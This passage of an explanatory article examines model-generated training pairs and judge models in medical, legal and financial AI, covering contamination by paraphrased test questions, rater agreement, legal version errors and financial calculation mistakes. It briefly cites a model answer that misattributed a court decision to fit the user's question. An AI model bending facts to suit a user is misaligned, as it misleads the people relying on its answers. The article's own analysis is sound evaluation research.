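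No clinician marked these answers, so it isn't clear which judge was most accurate. The team tried the other judges only on StethoLM's answers. A judge that accepted more varied wording might have raised the rivals' scores more than StethoLM's and narrowed its lead.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a judge that reads two models' answers to an expert's clinical question, picks a winner or declares a tie, and scores both from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. They measured how well its choices agreed with those of a panel of 204 human raters, correcting for chance agreement.

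| | Judge model | Average human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, ties included | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Agreement with the panel, ties excluded | 0.49 | 0.54 |

About 60% of the raters agreed with the rest of the panel more than the judge did. The team calls the judge statistically indistinguishable from a typical rater because its agreement was within two standard deviations of the human average. But the raters varied so much that, with ties included, even a judge with an agreement of −0.13, which is worse than chance, would have met this standard.

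The judge did worst on the two safety criteria, harmlessness and fairness. People scored the answers they preferred 0.76 points higher for harmlessness than the answers they rejected, and 0.48 points higher for fairness. For the judge, both differences were 0.03. On the other seven criteria, its differences were roughly a third as large as people's. The researchers conclude that the judge can't show whether a model is harmless and fair enough for use.

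Two verdicts printed in the paper illustrate other weaknesses. In the first, a radiologist at a Lausanne hospital asks how to scan an injured cyclist, and the judge prefers an answer partly because it mentions the hospital's advanced scanners. The question named the hospital but did not describe its equipment. In the second, about blood markers after a brain injury, the judge criticizes an answer for omitting a protein called neurofilament light chain, then two sentences later credits the same answer with identifying that protein.

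### Do models favor their own family?

A judge model might prefer answers in its own style, which would be a problem for Fully Open Meditron if GPT-OSS-120B, which generated the training pairs, also judged the trained models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested this by having eight judges compare Apertus 70B before and after fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred the fine-tuned version 76.1% of the time (counting ties as half), and the other seven preferred it 73.2% to 93.7% of the time. For EuroLLM 22B, GPT-OSS-120B preferred the original model, while two Qwen judges preferred the fine-tuned one.

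Qwen3-30B didn't favor its own style either. It was the judge that more often preferred the original Apertus 70B to the version trained on Qwen3-30B's own pairs.

These results count against a strong preference for a model's own style, but they don't rule out a weak one. GPT-OSS-120B might have judged the fine-tuned models even less favorably if another model had written their training data. Clinicians' preferences for the same answers would help settle the question.

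A generator could also favor its own family when it writes the questions, by asking about things that its relatives happen to know. Two of the six publicly available models in Colelough and colleagues' ranking experiment were Llamas, and a Llama model had written the questions. That proves little without the scores of all the models that took the test. A better check is to have two models each write a test from the same passages and then take both tests. The results might look like this:

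| | Test written by A | Test written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 80% |
| Model B | 82% | 84% |

Model A leads B by 88 to 82 on the test A wrote and trails by 80 to 84 on the test B wrote. The models' combined advantage on their own tests is (88 − 80) − (82 − 84) = 10 points, or an average of five per model. The subtraction cancels out any overall difference in the models' ability or the tests' difficulty. Averaged over both tests, A leads by only one point.

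### Paraphrased test questions

A generator can leak a test into the training data without copying it. It may have seen the test in its own training, or a developer may have given it sample questions that closely resemble the test. Suppose a test contains this question:

"A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has an eGFR of 27. Which of her drugs should the doctor stop?"

A generator might write this one for training:

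"Kidney tests for a diabetic man of 61 show a filtration rate of 26. Which medicine is no longer safe for him?"

Both questions ask for the same fact about metformin, but they have no two consecutive words in common, so a program that searches for shared runs of words will miss the match. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used such a program to remove test questions from their corpus, and they acknowledge that it could miss paraphrases.

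If a model would otherwise score a, the training data contains paraphrases of a share c of the test, and the model remembers a share m of those answers, its expected score is

a + cm(1 − a)

If a model that would have scored 70% on a test were trained on paraphrases of 20% of the questions and memorized the answers to 90% of those, its score would rise to 75.4%. That 5.4-point gain is nearly as large as many of the gains that developers report from fine-tuning.

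Learning the fact about metformin isn't cheating, since a doctor needs to know it too. But a test samples a much larger body of knowledge. If training covers the sampled facts more thoroughly than the rest, the score no longer shows how much the model knows about the rest.

Using a test published after the generator's training ended gives some protection against the generator having already seen the questions. The generation prompts in Fully Open Meditron list GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, and MedXpertQA came out in 2025, so the generator is unlikely to have seen that test as published. Individual questions in it may be older.

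The separation is less clear for the expert-written clinical vignettes. The team describes using one part of the collection to generate training vignettes and another to compare models, but reports 24,679 source vignettes for generation and 24,681 for evaluation. Both numbers may refer to the whole collection, in which case the two parts could still be separate.

A developer can also use a model to find the training pairs closest in meaning to each test question. Someone then has to decide which matches are paraphrases and which only cover the same subject.

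### Physicians' checklists and fresh cases

In HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, the medical standards come from people, because physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation.

The checklists may also make rankings more stable. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report the HealthBench scores that two judges gave 13 models. The smaller judge's scores were 6 to 14 points lower, but the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.98. Both judges were Qwen models, though, and the 13 models differed widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank consistently. The paper is also unclear on whether both judges scored the whole test.

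Writing checklists takes physicians a lot of time. HealthBench is also public and its questions don't change, so later models can train on them or on paraphrases of them.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding new cases every week. Its cases come from questions that verified physicians have answered in four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. One model extracts the patient's story, the question and the advice. A second compares the advice with medical literature and discards the case if they conflict. The test had 2,756 cases when the paper appeared.

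A small model, Qwen3-4B, then turns each physician's advice into a checklist of about six items. Each item has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for harmful or false statements. GPT-4.1 marks which items an answer meets. The score is the total weight of those items divided by the total positive weight, and a negative result counts as zero. The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

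Thirty-two of the 38 models scored lower on cases posted after their knowledge cutoffs. Yan and colleagues treat this as confirmation of widespread contamination, but the largest drop was only about four points, and changes in medical knowledge or harder new cases could also explain the lower scores. The models were tested on many of the same new cases, so slightly harder ones would have lowered most of the scores.

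Access to medical literature helped Qwen3-14B more than GPT-5.2 on cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B scored 15.5% on the full test and 8.7% on the new cases, but access to the literature raised its score on the new cases to 15.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on the full test and 36.8% on the new cases, or 37.2% with the literature. Qwen's recovery suggests that it lacked knowledge, but the team didn't test whether the literature would have helped as much with the older cases.

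People play a smaller part in the marking than in HealthBench. Two physicians checked 50 cases and approved 96% and 91% of the checklist items. The correlation between GPT-4.1's checklist-based scores and the physicians' scores was 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a judge model without a checklist. With only 50 cases, the true correlation for the checklist method could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Each checklist comes from advice in an online discussion, so an answer that recommends a different but equally good treatment may lose marks.

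HealthBench and LiveMedBench don't rank models the same way. Yan and colleagues compared the scores of four:

| Model | HealthBench | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 5.1% |

Claude ranks first on LiveMedBench, by a small margin, and third on the other test. The rank correlation between the tests is 0.4, but four models are too few for this to be reliable. The tests differ in their questions, languages and checklists, so the scores alone can't show which ranking a hospital should trust. GPT-4.1 was the judge on LiveMedBench, and its scores put its own answers third.

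## Do law and finance face the same problems?

Developers of legal and financial models also depend on generated pairs. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* found that general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written most of the fine-tuning data for legal models. Legal pairs have much the same problems as medical ones, and some of the problems are worse. In finance, many answers are numbers that a program can calculate, but the program still needs the right figures.

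### Legal answers depend on place and date

*Asking For An Old Friend*, the German test for which experts kept 312 of 697 generated pairs, includes a question about a tenant who objects to the termination of a lease in an email sent on February 20, 2025. The objection is formally valid because German law has accepted emails for this purpose since January 1, 2025. Before that date, the tenant would have needed a signed letter.

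New medical advice usually replaces the old advice for every patient, but an old version of a law often still governs earlier events. In another question from the test, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, although an amendment that August would have allowed it. A developer could delete pairs written from the old metformin label, but therefore can't simply delete pairs written from old statutes. Each pair needs a jurisdiction, the date of the events, and the version of the law that applied then.

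Models often apply the wrong version of the law. On 115 questions about changes made after its training data ended, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time, and its reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so some of the 40% were probably lucky guesses. It reached the right outcome 47% of the time with ordinary web search, and 83% of the time when a program searched only the provisions in force on the relevant date.

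Models also confuse jurisdictions. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that small Qwen models answering questions about Bangladesh from memory repeatedly cited India's 1973 Code of Criminal Procedure instead of Bangladesh's 1898 code. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) describes an answer that attributed a British Columbia decision to the courts of Yukon to fit the user's question.

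### Real citations that don't support the claim

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* examined 5,140 citations in answers from 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. A program that checked only whether each provision exists would catch about 3% of the faulty citations. A judge model sorted the citations. A legal expert and two students checked a sample and agreed with the model in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a faulty citation. How well an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to whether it was correct.

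Automatically replacing a false citation can make an error harder to notice. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) tested replacing statutes that models had invented with the real ones closest in meaning. Lawyers judged the replacement correct for 84% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Llama 3.1 405B's. After a wrong replacement, the answer cites a real statute, so searching for that statute no longer reveals the mistake.

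People can often agree on whether a citation supports a claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three analysts with litigation experience gave the same verdict on nine of ten sampled US citations. The researchers had altered some of the citations to make them wrong, and such errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

### When lawyers disagree

Lawyers agree less on how the law applies. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two researchers trained in French law judged whether passages from court decisions applied an article of law without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of cases (kappa 0.33). The team thinks many of the 339 disputed cases may be ambiguous. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), two participants answering the same questions about Portuguese law agreed 62.4% of the time on average.

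A gold label from one lawyer may therefore be only one defensible view. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study of 17 US law professors. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 means no random variation. If one grader has a reliability of r, the average of k graders should have a reliability of

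kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This formula also gives 0.96 for 17 professors. It gives 0.81 for three, and a developer would need seven to exceed 0.9. Using seven would be expensive, because *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal practice, reports an average of three expert hours per item. Adding graders reduces only random variation, so it can't settle a real dispute about the law.

*SoK* cites evidence that graders are also biased toward length and legal jargon, both of which language models produce easily. Judge models may not help much. For *IndicIPR-QA* (2026), three small models scored 4,462 pairs about Indian intellectual property law on four criteria, and they agreed on all four scores for only 8.0% of the pairs.

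### Pairs written from statutes and judgments

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) generated training pairs from German statutes, while *Autodata* (2026) used court opinions. The table compares both with Mahadi and colleagues' project.

| Project | Source | Pairs kept | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir and colleagues | German civil, criminal, social and constitutional law | 23,905 of 31,777 | A model that saw only the statute |
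| Mahadi and colleagues | Six Bangladeshi acts and three schedules | 2,165 | The researchers, who kept no log |
| *Autodata* | 7,800 court opinions and other legal documents | About 2,800 | A judge model |

None of these projects provides an error rate based on lawyers' review, so there is much less evidence than in medicine. Mahadi and colleagues did not keep their rejected drafts, so nobody can calculate the rate for their project. The German test comes closest, but its experts rejected some pairs because the change in the law was only editorial or made no difference to the outcome, not because the answer was wrong.

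Bashir and colleagues compared a simple prompt with one that requested four levels of difficulty, from explaining a clause to combining several provisions. In one of the question-answer pairs, an heir asks whether to wait for court proceedings before getting access to a dead brother's belongings. The answer, based on a single sentence of the German Civil Code ("Possession passes to the heir"), is that the heir has legal possession immediately and need not wait. That is a reasonable inference about possession, but the quoted sentence doesn't settle whether a landlord must let the heir in. Only 441 of the retained pairs, under 2%, combine several provisions, although real disputes often require this.

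The table shows accuracy on open questions about the Civil Code, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Simple pairs | Graded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.8% | 46.6% | 76.4% |

The graded pairs worked much better, but only they went through the filter, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. On multiple-choice questions about the same code, the graded pairs raised accuracy by only 4.2 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma. Some of the larger gains on open questions may therefore come from the models learning the expected form of an answer, such as naming the relevant section.

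Mahadi and colleagues put the relevant provision in every training prompt to teach small models to use the law they are given. With retrieved statutes, their smallest model's score on an English version of the 2022 bar exam rose from 2 to 34 out of 100. A question counted only if the model got it right in all three runs. Random guessing among four options would score about 1.6 (100 × ¼³), so the initial score was little better than chance. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no clear overall gain.

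*Autodata* had a model write a question and a weighted marking scheme from each document. Many questions were too hard for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model being trained. The training method compares several answers to one question and rewards the better ones, so the model learns nothing if they all score zero. A judge model therefore sent questions back for revision, usually several times, until it rated them suitable. On a separate legal test graded by GPT-5, the small model scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on unrevised questions, and 0.441 after training on revised ones. An untuned Qwen model about 100 times larger scored 0.404. These results show that the questions were useful for training, but not that their marking schemes were legally correct.

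The correct answers can also come from court judgments. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) used a program to extract the facts, the plaintiff's claims and the cited statutes from Chinese civil judgments. The model is given the facts and claims, and the statutes the court cited serve as the correct answer. Two legally trained researchers checked about 1% of the judgments for extraction errors.

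### Financial answers computed by code

When a financial answer is a number, a generator can write a short program and let a computer work out the result, much as Shen and colleagues did with medical guidelines. Suppose a company's annual report contains this table, in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product revenue | 310 | 340 | 391 |
| Service revenue | 90 | 110 | 109 |
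| Total revenue | 400 | 450 | 500 |

The question is how much total revenue grew from 2024 to 2025, as a percentage. The generator writes:

```python
revenue_2024 = 450
revenue_2025 = 500
growth = (revenue_2025 - revenue_2024) / revenue_2024 * 100
```

The result is 11.1%. Running the program prevents mistakes in arithmetic, but not in choosing the numbers or the formula.

| Generator's mistake | Calculation | Result |
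|---|---|---|
| None | (500 − 450) / 450 | 11.1% |
| Used product revenue | (391 − 340) / 340 | 15.0% |
| Started from 2023 | (500 − 400) / 400 | 25.0% |
| Divided by the later year | (500 − 450) / 500 | 10.0% |

All four programs run without an error message and give plausible results, so a check for extreme values would accept them. Mistaken units can be even harder to detect. If the generator reads both totals as thousands of dollars, the growth rate is still 11.1%, but its answer to "How much did revenue rise?" is $50,000 instead of $50 million. *FinLLMs* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 to generate questions from financial formulas, found that its method neglected units.

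*V-FiLLM* (2026) reduces these risks by choosing the cells before writing the question. Its software labels every cell with the financial item, company, fiscal year and unit, then builds a calculation from the cells and words it as a question. If the labels are right, the software can't confuse product revenue with total revenue. But the data comes from invented companies, and real reports are less tidy.

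*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) starts from real company reports, so its software must first extract the tables and match up the periods. The software then runs standard formulas, and experts validate the question-answer pairs by majority vote. Some questions are missing necessary information by design. *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) gives the generator a worked calculation as a hint. This should help it choose the right figures, but it works only for questions that already have such a calculation.

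Harsha, Phogat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing question answering data from financial documents*, used several AI agents to select content from financial documents and write question-answer pairs for fine-tuning small models. They compared these models with the same models trained on manually written data. On questions like those in the manual data, only one of the models trained on generated pairs was competitive. On other questions, all of them did better than the models trained on manual data. This suggests that generated pairs can teach skills that transfer well, but it doesn't show how many of the pairs were wrong.

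### How the fields compare with medicine

| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program compute the answer? | Sometimes, from thresholds | Seldom, except for deadlines and amounts | Often, from reported figures |
| How do sources change? | New guidelines replace old ones | Laws change on set dates, but old versions still govern earlier events | New reports appear every quarter or year |
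| Do experts agree? | Often on facts, less on which answer is best | Often on whether a citation fits, less on how the law applies | Probably on standard formulas, less on judgments |
| When does an error show? | Within hours or after many years | When a court or opponent checks, perhaps years later | When someone recalculates the figure or loses money |

The finance column has the least evidence behind it. Medical researchers have measured how often experts find errors in generated pairs and how well those experts agree with each other. There are few comparable figures in law and even fewer in finance, where most results are test scores.

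A program can also compute part of a legal answer. In another German question, a negligent auditor causes a loss of €1.2 million in March 2020, when the law capped liability at €1 million. A program can return the smaller number, €1 million. Under the current cap of €1.5 million, it would return the full loss. But it can't determine whether the auditor was negligent, just as a program for the metformin label can't weigh benefits and risks for a particular patient.

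Financial figures for past periods usually stay the same, but a company can restate them. A question-answer pair should therefore record which report a figure came from as well as the year it describes. For example, "What revenue did the 2025 report give for 2024?" has the same answer after the next report comes out, unlike "What is the company's latest revenue?"

Errors that show quickly are easier to correct. An overdose of a blood thinner can cause bleeding within days, while the harm from the old peanut advice took years to recognize. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute, and by then a developer may have trained several models on the same faulty example. Anyone with the company's report can recalculate a growth rate in a minute, but they have little reason to check a plausible figure such as 15%.
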